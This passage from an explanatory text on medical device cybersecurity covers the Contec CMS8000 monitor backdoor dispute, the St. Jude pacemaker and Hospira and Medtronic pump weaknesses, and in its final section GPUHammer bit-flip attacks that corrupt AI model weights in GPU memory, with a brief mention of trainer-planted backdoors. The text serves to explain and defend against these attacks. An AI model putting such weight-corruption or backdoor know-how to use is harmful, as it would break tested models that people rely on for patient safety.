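There is little public evidence of real attacks on scans. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but this claim is hard to establish without data.

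Researchers have also set up decoy DICOM servers to see what strangers do with them. Brüggemann and colleagues recorded 3,425 DICOM requests over nine months. About 87% only checked whether the server responded, and another 12% searched for records. Yaben and colleagues also found that most visitors to their decoys stopped after a first check, but suspected that skilled intruders had recognised the decoys and left.

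The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that scans are not being altered. The three radiologists noticed almost none of the tampering in 60 altered scans, and a hospital that does not sign its images has no routine way to detect changes.

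## A bedside monitor with a hidden network function

A digital signature added at the scanner can expose later changes to a scan, but it doesn't help if someone has replaced the scanner's software, because the altered scanner would put a valid signature on a false image. In January 2025, the US FDA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect hospitals and other essential services from computer attacks, warned hospitals about a weakness of this kind in a bedside monitor, the Contec CMS8000. The monitor could load new software from a fixed network address without checking who had supplied it, and it sent patients' data to the same address. CISA called this a backdoor. A security firm that took one of the monitors apart thought bad design was the more likely explanation.

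### What the agencies found

The CMS8000 tracks a patient's heart rhythm, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Its maker, Contec Medical Systems, is based in China and sells to hospitals, clinics and home-care providers in the United States and the European Union. Resellers also sell the monitor under other names, such as the Epsimed MN-120, so a hospital may own a CMS8000 without realising it.

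An anonymous researcher reported the flaws to CISA. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the agency's staff were checking whether Contec's repairs worked when they looked into odd network traffic that the researcher had sent them. They found the hidden function in all three firmware versions they examined.

CISA and the FDA published their warnings on 30 January 2025. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) lists three problems: an outsider might take control of the monitor or stop it working, the software contains a backdoor, and once connected to the internet, the monitor collects patient data and sends them out of the hospital. The first problem includes a programming error separate from the hidden function. The headlines were about the hidden function, but CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor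 (Update A)* gives the programming error a higher severity score, 9.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

To test the data leak, CISA's staff set up a simulated network and an invented patient, and connected a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and heart sensors to the monitor. As soon as the monitor started, it began sending the readings and the patient's details to a computer that stood in for the outside address. When the monitor used the real address, the staff saw only attempts to connect. The test shows that the monitor would send patient data out of a hospital, but it doesn't show that anyone received such data.

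### Where the readings go

A bedside monitor measures a patient's vital signs and uses the readings to trigger alarms. Suppose a nurse sets the alarm to sound when blood oxygen falls below 90%. If the patient's level falls to 82% while altered software reports 97%, the alarm stays silent and the screen looks normal. Falsely abnormal readings can also do harm, because a doctor may treat a drop in blood pressure that never happened.

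The CMS8000 can also pass its readings to other hospital systems. Some hospitals run software that uses vital signs to predict which patients are about to deteriorate, and its developers will have measured its accuracy on readings they trusted. Suppose the software missed 5% of deteriorating patients in a test on genuine readings, and someone then makes 20 of a hospital's 200 monitors always report normal values. If the software relies on those values alone, it misses every deteriorating patient on the 20 monitors. The overall miss rate rises to 14.5%, assuming that patients on all the monitors are equally likely to deteriorate. Retesting the software on genuine readings would still give 5%, because the software itself hasn't changed.

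Ordinary faults tend to affect one monitor at a time. If each of the 20 monitors on a ward independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, two or more will fail on the same day only about once in 5,300 days. However, the FDA warned that someone could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a network at once, in which case a spare of the same model would be no use as a backup.

The agency also told staff to look for differences between the displayed vital signs and the patient's actual condition. This is a sound check because a nurse's own observations do not pass through the monitor. But while a nurse can count a pulse by hand, checking blood oxygen takes another instrument, and hospitals buy monitors because no one can do either all day for every patient.

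### Backdoor or bad design

The dispute over intent began within days. The competing analysis came from Team82, the research group of the security firm Claroty, on 2 February 2025, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*.

CISA had argued that the function was "very unlikely" to be an alternative way of installing updates. A properly designed update system checks that a file is genuine before installing it and keeps track of versions, but the Contec function did neither. It overwrote files without recording which ones, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. The address belonged to a university and had no link to a medical device manufacturer or a hospital. The firmware also gave the address as a number instead of a registered name, which CISA thought would give whoever was responsible some deniability.

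Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* describes how Team82 bought a monitor, extracted its firmware and compared it with the manuals. The manuals from Contec and several resellers openly print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, which collects readings from all the beds. In a hospital that follows these instructions, the monitor's readings and update requests go to that computer. On this account, Contec's mistake was to choose an address that belongs to someone on the public internet instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital sets up its network differently, the same traffic can leave the hospital's network.

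Team82's researchers could trigger the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was starting up, which suggests that an attacker would have to be nearby. They also found no computer at the address offering files for the monitor to install.

Much of CISA's evidence does little to settle the question, because both a secret entrance and a badly made update function would be expected to lack checks and records. The manuals are more informative, because a company that wanted to hide a channel would have little reason to print its address. CISA's revision of 25 February kept the word "backdoor" but moved some way towards Claroty's account. It says that a user triggers the function by trying to update the monitor from its menu, and it adds a second, similar function that Claroty had reported.

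Claroty's case also has gaps. The button press matters only for replacing software. The monitor sends out patient data without it, and the programming error that CISA scored at 9.8 does not depend on it either. Printing the address is only partial disclosure, and Claroty does not report that the manuals told hospitals the monitor would install unchecked files from there. The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality "that device users are not told about" and that can let unauthorised people past security controls. This definition does not require bad intent, so the two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call the function a backdoor.

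Claroty said that, without further intelligence, an insecure design was the most likely explanation for the hidden network function. SecurityWeek's headline, *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*, presented this as fact. The public evidence favours carelessness but cannot rule out a deliberate choice.

A safety guarantee assumes that the software in use is the software that was tested, and that the readings are real. A monitor that installs files without checking their origin cannot support either assumption, whatever its designers intended. Team82 demonstrated this at Claroty's own conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warnings. Its researchers used the weakness to take control of a monitor, then showed false vital signs on it and, in another scenario, made it unusable, as ransomware would.

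Intent matters more for the remedy. A hospital can reasonably ask Contec for a repair if the company was careless, but it has little reason to install anything else Contec sends if the function was deliberate. Claroty argued that the distinction should also affect how hospitals rank the problem against others, though it still advised them to prioritize it and to replace the monitors unless Contec changed the firmware.

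### What the FDA had cleared

The CMS8000 came on the market around 2005, according to a trade article by Phil Englert, so it had been on sale for about 20 years when the agencies issued their warnings. The FDA cleared it for sale in the United States on 28 June 2011. Neither agency has said when Contec added the hidden function, which may be newer than the product.

According to the 2011 clearance documents, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, Contec tested the accuracy of the blood oxygen and blood pressure readings on people. It also ran bench tests of electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and the performance of the heart, pressure and breathing-gas measurements. The summary in those documents lists no test of whether someone could replace the software. The FDA found the monitor "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a comparison that would not reveal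 a weakness the two products shared.

More accuracy testing would not have found the function, because it does not alter any reading until someone uses it. A monitor that contains it can therefore pass every comparison with a reference instrument. The researcher's evidence came from network traffic, which none of the listed tests examined.

Some monitors also differed from the authorised product without any tampering. The FDA had authorised only a wired network connection, but knew that some units might come with Wi-Fi or cellular connections.

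### Disconnection, recall and patch

Contec had tried to fix the fault before it became public. It sent CISA trial versions of new firmware on 9 November and 17 December 2024, and CISA found the hidden function in both. The second version left the monitor's wired network connection switched off, but the hidden function switched it back on.

In January, with no working repair available, the FDA told anyone who relied on remote monitoring, where staff follow the vital signs from another place, to unplug the device and stop using it. It said everyone else could keep using it as a local monitor, with the network cable unplugged and any wireless connection disabled. If they could not disable the wireless connection, the FDA told them to stop using the monitor too. CISA recommended taking the monitors off hospital networks, or at least blocking traffic to the addresses in the firmware.

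A monitor disconnected on this advice is useful only to someone in the room. Pulling out the cable prevents further changes over the network, but it does not restore the original software if someone has already replaced it. The FDA warned that a monitor or its network might already have been compromised.

Nobody seems to know how many monitors were involved. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, guessed "thousands", but Healthcare Purchasing News' *Cybersecurity Weakness Discovered in Certain Contec Patient Monitors* made clear that he was speculating. He put the problem "at the top of the list for the potential for patient harm".

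A recall in the FDA's middle category followed on 14 May 2025, according to a letter from US senator Tom Cotton (2026). On 2 July, the FDA announced a patch from Contec. It removes the monitor's networking altogether, which makes the January advice permanent. Hospitals that want to watch patients from a central station still have to buy a different monitor. The FDA told patients and clinicians not to install the patch themselves, because it needs specialised expertise, and directed hospitals' technical staff to ask Contec for it.

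In March 2026, the latest entry in the FDA's notice was still the one from 2 July 2025. Further down, the notice still had a line from January saying that no patch was available, so a technician who skipped to the recommendations could wrongly conclude that no patch existed.

The FDA said in January 2025 that it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to the flaws, and it did not change that statement when it announced the patch. CISA also had no reports of public exploitation. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the hidden function leaves no list of the files it replaces, and staff who missed a patient's decline because of a false reading might well blame an ordinary fault.

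### Contec's own controls

An FDA investigator inspected Contec's site in Qinhuangdao, China, from 9 to 12 June 2025, shortly before the patch came out. The FDA's warning letter of 2 October, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), says the company had not adequately applied its own risk management procedure to the CMS8000's software. In March, Contec had closed a file on corrective measures without documenting that one of them, a cybersecurity management plan, was complete. The plan took effect 11 weeks later, on 5 June.

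The letter also criticised the recall. Contec had not checked whether customers understood what to do, and its report to the FDA left out a paragraph that was in the letter to customers. A patch protects only the monitors it is installed on, so a misunderstood recall can leave the fault in place.

Another finding, about the company's software testing as a whole, was that its test plans did not set pass marks in advance. This lets a company decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, had fixed the rates that its program had to beat.

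Contec had replied to the inspection in July with revised procedures and training records. The FDA judged parts of the reply inadequate, mainly because the company had not reviewed its earlier corrective measures and complaints. The agency said it was taking steps to refuse all of Contec's devices entry to the United States until the company addressed the violations.

### Florida's investigation and a senator's request

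The Capitolist's *James Uthmeier Subpoenas Chinese Medical Device Firm Over Security Concerns* reports that Florida's attorney general demanded information from Contec and Epsimed. In a statement, the attorney general accused the companies of concealing the monitor's weaknesses and selling a device that "transmitted patient information to China". CISA's test supports the claim that the monitor would try to send such data. Whether a particular hospital's data left its network depends on how the hospital had set up that network.

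Cotton's letter of 26 May 2026 asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices that the FDA had cleared before 29 March 2023, because stricter security requirements for new devices did not cover them. The cut-off date makes sense, since the CMS8000 was one of these older devices. Limiting the review to Chinese-made devices is harder to justify if Claroty is right, because manufacturers anywhere can build an update function that doesn't check its files.

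## Pacemakers that were updated and drug pumps that were withdrawn

In 2016 an investment firm alleged that strangers could interfere with pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company. The firm stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell, but the FDA confirmed its central allegation. In 2017 St. Jude's new owner, Abbott, recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States for a firmware update. Doctors cannot unplug a pacemaker as they can a bedside monitor, and some patients depend on one for every heartbeat. Doctors therefore had to weigh the update's risks, for which the FDA published failure rates, against the unknown risk of an attack. Drug pumps stay outside the body, so the remedy was sometimes to replace them.

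### The short seller's report

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to the heart when it beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can also give a shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm. Many of St. Jude's implants communicated by radio with Merlin@home, a transmitter in the patient's house that passed readings to the doctor.

On 25 August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on these products, based on research by the security company MedSec. Muddy Waters is a short seller, so it borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The report, reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, discloses that the firm had bet against St. Jude and had agreed to pay MedSec according to the profits from that investment.

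Muddy Waters wrote that it had seen demonstrations of two kinds of attack, one that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery. It thought even low-level hackers could exploit the main weaknesses. It predicted a recall and at least two years without sales of products that brought in 46% of St. Jude's revenue in 2015.

Security researchers normally warn a manufacturer before they publish. Muddy Waters and MedSec did not, saying they doubted that St. Jude would put patients before profits. The US Department of Homeland Security had investigated the devices in 2014, and the weaknesses seemed to persist. The two firms withheld the technical details from the public and said they were giving the government a version of the report.

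St. Jude's chief technology officer called the allegations "absolutely untrue". The next day the company said that most of the observations applied to older versions of its products (Finkle, 2016, *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*). The short seller, Muddy Waters Research, replied in *STJ* that the company had offered little substance and had admitted several key points.

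Researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced the error messages in the report's screenshots without any security fault being present, so the screenshots did not prove that an attack had worked. "We're not saying the report is false," said Kevin Fu, who led the university's centre for medical device security, but he called the evidence inconclusive. Pressman (2016), in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, reported these findings and noted that St. Jude's shares had fallen by as much as 10% on the day the report was published.

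In September St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and others. Healthcare Innovation's *St. Jude Medical Sues Muddy Waters Over Allegations* quotes St. Jude's accusation that the defendants had spread false information to profit from a fall in its share price.

### What the FDA confirmed

On 9 January 2017, days after Abbott completed its $25 billion purchase of St. Jude, the FDA confirmed that someone could alter a Merlin@home transmitter and use it to reprogram a patient's implant. The agency's notice, reproduced by Payne (2017) in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices*, lists a drained battery, wrong pacing and unnecessary shocks as possible results. The FDA knew of no patients who had been harmed and judged that the transmitter's benefits outweighed the risk. St. Jude released a patch the same day, which the transmitters downloaded automatically.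 CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with discovering the vulnerability and reports that St. Jude validated it.

In August 2017 the FDA confirmed a weakness in the pacemakers themselves that could let someone close to the patient bypass the check on who was sending commands. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits MedSec again and states that researchers had publicly demonstrated such an attack. It rates the skill needed as high, although the FDA noted that the equipment was on general sale.

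| What Muddy Waters claimed in August 2016 | What later emerged |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could send commands to the implants | The FDA confirmed this, first through altered transmitters and then for the pacemakers themselves |
| An attack could drain the battery or cause harmful pacing | The FDA confirmed that both were possible, and knew of no case |
| A third type of implant, which MedSec had not tested, probably had similar weaknesses | St. Jude's updates covered this type too |
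| Screenshots showed that an attack had disabled implants | The Michigan researchers got the same messages without an attack |
| Low-level hackers could exploit the main weaknesses | CISA judged that an attacker would need high skill |
| A recall would probably stop sales for at least two years | Abbott recalled the pacemakers for an update and kept making them with new firmware |

Muddy Waters had also believed that its disclosure could stop the sale to Abbott (Fortune, 2017).

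The FDA then examined how St. Jude had handled the risks. In a warning letter of 12 April 2017, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686*, the agency wrote that the company had commissioned an outside security assessment of its defibrillators and related equipment, dated April 2014, but had not carried the findings accurately into its own risk ratings. Several risks therefore appeared acceptable in those ratings, although the assessment had found that the company had not adequately controlled them. The FDA did not say whether these were the weaknesses that MedSec later found.

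The letter also describes a gap in testing. St. Jude required the transmitter to open its network connections only to authorised equipment. Its testers checked that the connections opened to authorised equipment, but their procedures did not require them to check that other equipment was refused, so a transmitter that accepted connections from any equipment would have passed.

A separate fault in the defibrillators had already been linked to a death. Deposits of lithium could short-circuit the battery and drain it early. St. Jude underestimated how often this happened because it counted only the cases it had classed as "confirmed" and left out others in which its battery supplier had found evidence of the same fault. In November 2014 its managers and medical advisers heard that no serious injury or death was directly related to the deposits, although in August the company had finished analysing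 the device from the first related death. St. Jude later agreed to pay $27 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly sold defective heart devices between 2014 and 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million*.

### The short seller's interest

Muddy Waters had a financial reason to exaggerate, but the FDA, CISA and St. Jude itself checked its central claim and found a real weakness. Its financial motive matters more for the claims that were harder to check quickly, such as how easy an attack would be and how long sales would stop, which proved the least accurate.

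Muddy Waters Research states in its current terms of use that it intends to begin closing most of its bets as soon as it publishes a report, so it can profit from the market's first reaction before anyone has verified the report. St. Jude also had a financial interest, because Abbott had offered $85 a share for the company and a confirmed safety problem could have threatened the sale.

Early publication had a drawback for patients, who learned of the weakness more than four months before the transmitter patch and a year before the pacemaker update. Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist on MedSec's board, was advising his patients to unplug their transmitters. In January the FDA told patients to keep them plugged in, because an unplugged transmitter could neither receive the patch nor send readings to the doctor.

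On the other hand, patients later told the FDA that they wanted to hear of a threat as soon as someone identified it, even if no remedy existed. The FDA's findings about the 2014 assessment also partly support the doubts about St. Jude, but they don't show that the company would have ignored a private warning from MedSec.

Abbott inherited the lawsuit. In May 2017 Muddy Waters published part of a proposed settlement that would have barred the firm from telling the government about security flaws in Abbott's devices unless it received a subpoena, notified Abbott and then waited 14 days. Abbott confirmed the passage was genuine but said Muddy Waters had left out the next sentence, which disclaimed any wish to interfere with government inquiries, according to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017). The two sides later settled, according to a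 note accompanying Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017).

### The risk of the repair

Abbott announced the pacemaker recall on 28 August 2017. It covered six models (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*), and a further 280,000 affected pacemakers were outside the United States (ITPro, *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*). The recall consisted of a clinic visit, in which a doctor or nurse installed new firmware by radio. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. Afterwards, any equipment trying to communicate with the pacemaker had to prove that it was authorised.

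CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's notice, which lists the rates at which St. Jude's earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. Multiplying each rate by 465,000, the number of affected American patients, gives the number of failures to expect if all of them had the update.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 749 |
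| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |
| Diagnostic data lost | none reported | – |

The figure of 14 is uncertain, partly because the FDA did not publish how many earlier updates the 0.003% rate was based on. If St. Jude had seen one complete failure in about 33,000 updates, for example, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.014%, or 66 patients among 465,000. The estimate also assumes that the new update would fail at the same rate as the earlier ones.

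The FDA's advice made these failures less dangerous. The agency told clinics to print or store each patient's settings before the update and to check the pacemaker afterwards. For patients whose hearts depend on pacing, it told doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were at hand. A pacemaker failure there is much less dangerous than one while the patient is driving, because staff can restore pacing quickly.

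The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. If only one replacement operation in 100 caused a serious complication, replacing all 465,000 would harm about 4,650 people, over 300 times the number of complete failures expected from the update.

### The missing rate of attack

The update was worthwhile for a patient if it reduced the risk of a serious attack by more than the risk it added. If an attack and a complete failure of the pacemaker would do equal harm, the update had to prevent an attack on at least one patient in about 33,000 over the remaining life of the pacemakers. Doctors could estimate the risk of the update but had no estimate of the risk of an attack to compare it with.

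The rule of three cannot fill the gap, because the rule works only if future patients face the same risk as past ones. Most of the past years came before anyone had publicised the weakness, and one capable attacker could change the rate overnight. None of the 465,000 patients had reported an attack, so the rule would put the upper limit on the risk at about 0.00065% (3 divided by 465,000). That is less than a quarter of the update's rate of complete failure, and would imply that everyone should have refused the update.

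The rule also depends on people recognising an attack. A deliberately drained battery might look like an ordinary failure, and St. Jude had repeatedly recorded the cause of early battery failures in its defibrillators as undetermined.

The FDA therefore left the decision about updating pacemakers to patients and their doctors. They were to discuss it at the next regular visit and consider how much the patient depended on pacing, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. The device's age mattered because a patient whose battery was nearly exhausted would soon need a new pacemaker anyway, and Abbott installed the new firmware in every pacemaker it made from 28 August 2017.

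In April 2018 Abbott extended the updates to 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). About 350,000 patients had one of these devices (Sophos, 2018, *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch*). This time the FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients, though still at a regular visit and subject to the preferences of patient and doctor (American Hospital Association, 2018). The advice was probably firmer because the update also made the defibrillator vibrate if its battery began to drain abnormally. That fault, unlike the security weakness, was known to have killed patients.

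Some older defibrillators could not take the new firmware. Doctors could switch off the device's radio instead, but the patient then loses wireless monitoring at home. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, said in 2013 that he had asked for the wireless function of his own defibrillator to be disabled to prevent tampering.

### How the updates turned out

By November 2019, doctors around the world had installed about 406,000 updates in Abbott's pacemakers and defibrillators. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports a complication rate of 0.032%, or about 130 patients. About 80 of them felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and nearly 30 had minor problems such as dizziness. The rate of major harm, such as fainting, was 0.0002%, or one patient. About 16 patients needed further surgery.

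*Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon, Varma and colleagues, 2020) later found that 9 of 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 updated defibrillators had needed replacement because they stayed permanently in backup mode. Both rates are about 0.004%. At the FDA's forecast rate of 0.003%, the expected number of pacemaker failures is six or seven, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 22% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a pacemaker stuck in backup mode still paces the heart and has not completely lost its function, but the forecast was about the right size. At the observed rate, updating all 465,000 American pacemakers would have led to about 19 replacements.

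Most patients did not have the update. Abbott estimated that about 25% of its active implants had received it by September 2019, and Saxon and colleagues found 24%. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites an early study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. By contrast, the patch for home transmitters, which needed no visit or decision, is thought to have reached nearly all transmitters in active use.

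Patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have the update. Saxon and colleagues called deferring an update "a justifiable decision", since nobody had reported an attack. That argument is strongest for a dependent patient with an old device and weaker for someone whose pacemaker will last another ten years, because the absence of attacks so far is little evidence that none will happen in that time.

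The FDA reviewed Abbott's new firmware, and an outside security firm verified that it dealt with the weaknesses. But two years later about three-quarters of Abbott's active implants had not received an update, so evidence about the new firmware did not apply to them.

### Shocks from a defibrillator without the update

Leaving the old firmware in place also carried a risk. Qian, Channels and colleagues, in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, described a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator shocked her while she was sitting on her couch, and again two hours later. Her home transmitter had the 2017 patch, but her defibrillator still ran the old firmware.

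The transmitter had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode. In that mode it treats any heart rate above 146 beats a minute as life-threatening, whereas her doctors had set the limits at 160 and 214. She had a history of a less dangerous rhythm disturbance that could push her heart rate above 146, and this was the most likely cause of the shocks. Nobody could confirm it, because the device stores no heart traces in backup mode.

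According to Abbott figures cited by Qian and colleagues, such resets affected 0.30% of about 83,000 defibrillators monitored through Merlin@home, or roughly 250 devices. A second estimate, based on worldwide sales, was 0.19%. Both rates are at least 45 times the rate at which updated defibrillators needed replacement. A reset can be less serious than a replacement, since a doctor could restore this patient's settings without surgery and many resets presumably caused no shock. Even so, based on the known risks, updating these defibrillators was now the better choice, whatever the chance of an attack. The new firmware switches off the radio after a suspicious connection until a doctor has checked the device, and Abbott had received no reports of such resets in devices running it.

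One of the report's seven authors worked for Abbott, though the main facts came from the hospital's own examination of the device. The hospital then invited its other patients with old firmware to come in, and 61 had the update without an adverse reaction. That result gives almost no information about the rate of rare failures, because 61 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%.

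### Hospira's infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate, and many receive their settings over the hospital's network. In May 2015 the FDA warned that outsiders could change the settings of Hospira's LifeCare pumps, causing them to deliver too much or too little of a drug. It advised hospitals to assess the risk and isolate the pumps from the internet and untrusted networks (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*).

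On 31 July 2015 the FDA went further with another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, and strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using it. An intruder on a hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose. Billy Rios, an independent security researcher, had reported the weakness, and Hospira confirmed it. The FDA's advice came less than six weeks after the first federal advisory on the problem. Neither the agency nor Hospira knew of an attack or an injured patient.

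Hospitals could give up the Symbiq comparatively easily, because Hospira had already stopped making it for unrelated reasons and was helping customers move to other pumps. The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the Symbiq from their networks until the replacements arrived. Staff then had to update the pumps' drug lists by hand, which takes time and can lead to mistakes. As with the pacemakers, the protective measure carried its own risk, but nobody needed an operation.

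### Medtronic's insulin pumps and heart devices

On 27 June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could send unauthorised commands to Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps and change how much insulin they delivered. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. No update could adequately protect the pumps, so Medtronic recalled 11 models and offered patients replacements. While they waited, patients were to keep the pump under their control, avoid sharing its serial number and check their blood sugar often, as Menon reports.

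Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed in 2011 that he could interfere with his own Medtronic pump, and Rios and his colleague Jonathan Butts later pressed for action on the MiniMed models. The recall came nearly eight years after the first public demonstration. The FDA knew of no confirmed injury, and Medtronic had identified about 4,000 patients in the United States who might still be using the pumps. Because there were so few users and they could take the pumps off themselves, exchanging the devices was practical in a way that replacing 465,000 pacemakers was not.

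Other Medtronic products needed different remedies. In October 2018 the FDA warned about the equipment that clinics use to program the company's heart implants. The equipment downloaded its software updates without verifying that the connection was secure, so an attacker could get in through an update. Rios and Butts had also found this weakness, and a public federal advisory had described it that February. More than seven months after the advisory, Medtronic blocked the equipment from its update network, so its representatives had to deliver updates on USB drives.

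In March 2019 the FDA reported that Medtronic's defibrillators exchanged data with home monitors and clinic equipment without encrypting it or checking who was communicating. University and industry researchers had found the problem. No update was ready, and the FDA advised patients to use only monitors supplied by their healthcare providers.

Medtronic itself found the next weakness in its insulin pumps. In September 2022 the FDA warned that someone could gain access to a newer MiniMed system while its parts were being paired, and then make it deliver the wrong amount of insulin. Patients could keep their pumps and protect themselves immediately by giving up the convenience of remote dosing and pairing the parts only in private.

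Menon counted 18 FDA cybersecurity notices between June 2013 and January 2025 and found that none reported an injury or death. The list omits the Symbiq notice, which also reported none. This record is hard to interpret for insulin pumps, because low blood sugar is so common among people who take insulin that a doctor treating it would have little reason to suspect someone had tampered with the pump by radio.

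## Model weights changed after testing

Clinics knew which pacemakers had new firmware because a doctor or nurse had to install it, but an AI program's weights can change without anyone noticing. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a single fault in a graphics card's memory could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Publishers of AI models have begun to sign their files digitally, which exposes changes to the weights on disk. Signing doesn't expose faults like the one in the Toronto study, which happened after the computer had copied the weights into memory.

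### Why a test result belongs to one set of weights

Suppose the head-scan program that caught all 300 bleeds has 25 million weights. The 1% limit on its miss rate applies only to the program with those exact weights. Changing even one weight makes a different program, whose miss rate nobody has measured. A slight change to one weight usually makes no practical difference, but the old test cannot show whether a particular change was harmless.

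The new number takes up as much space as the old one, so the altered file keeps its name, length and format, and the program loads it without an error. A few trial scans may well give the same answers as before.

Developers who still have the original weights can compare the two versions, even on scans that nobody has diagnosed. If the versions agree on 3,000 ordinary scans, the rule of three puts the share on which they differ below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But if one scan in ten shows a bleed and all the differences fall on bleeds, the miss rate could have risen by up to one percentage point. The comparison also would not detect a change that acts only on inputs containing a secret signal, like the backdoors that a dishonest trainer can plant. Comparing the two files' hashes is quicker and more reliable, and if the hashes match, the old test result still applies.

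### The GPUHammer experiment

AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Before a model can run, the computer copies its weights from disk into the GPU's own memory. Memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer, in which intense activity in one area disturbs the electrical charge next to it and changes stored bits. Researchers had studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed it on a separate graphics card.

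They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies also rent out. In the four sections of memory they examined, they found eight bits they could change. They tested four of these bits on five well-known image classifiers, which sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. For each classifier and bit, they made 50 attempts, moving the classifier in memory so that the change hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

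| Model | Accuracy before | After a harmful fault | After a nearly harmless fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The harmful fault left the models no better than chance, since random guessing among 1,000 categories is 0.1% accurate. A second fault did equal damage, while the other two had almost no effect even in the worst of 50 attempts. With one of the harmful faults, it took an average of eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

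The position of the changed bit explains the difference. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, in a form of scientific notation:

weight = ± (1 + *m*/1024) × 2^(*e* − 15)

Here *m* holds the digits and *e* sets the scale. The harmful faults changed the highest bit of *e* from 0 to 1, which adds 16 to *e* and makes the weight 2^16, or 65,536, times as large. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and swamps the numbers the network combines with it. The other two faults changed bits of *m*, which altered the weight by at most about 0.1% in one case and 6% in the other.

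The faults did not seriously damage models with 32-bit weights, because none hit the corresponding bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

### What the experiment means for a medical program

The experiment assumed that the adversary could run programs on the same card as the victim, as cloud customers sometimes can, and that the card's error correction was off, which is the default. A hospital computer that runs only one supplier's software does not normally give strangers that access. Some Nvidia cards can also divide their memory between customers or serve only one customer, and Lin and colleagues concluded that either arrangement would prevent their attack on another customer's model.

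They found no faults on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 used in data centres and a laptop version of the RTX 3080, and could not establish why. The chips may be more resistant, or the A100's built-in error correction may have hidden any faults that occurred.

Users would quickly notice a photograph classifier that was wrong almost every time, but a failure in a medical program with only two possible answers could be less obvious. If 5% of scans showed a bleed and a fault made the head-scan program answer "no bleed" for every patient, it would miss every bleed, yet 95% of its answers would be correct. Its developers could still truthfully quote the 1% limit for the weights they had tested.

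The team tried to reduce accuracy as much as possible, so its results do not show that an attacker could use such a fault to make a program fail only for chosen patients. The team attacked freely available models in an isolated laboratory, not medical products.
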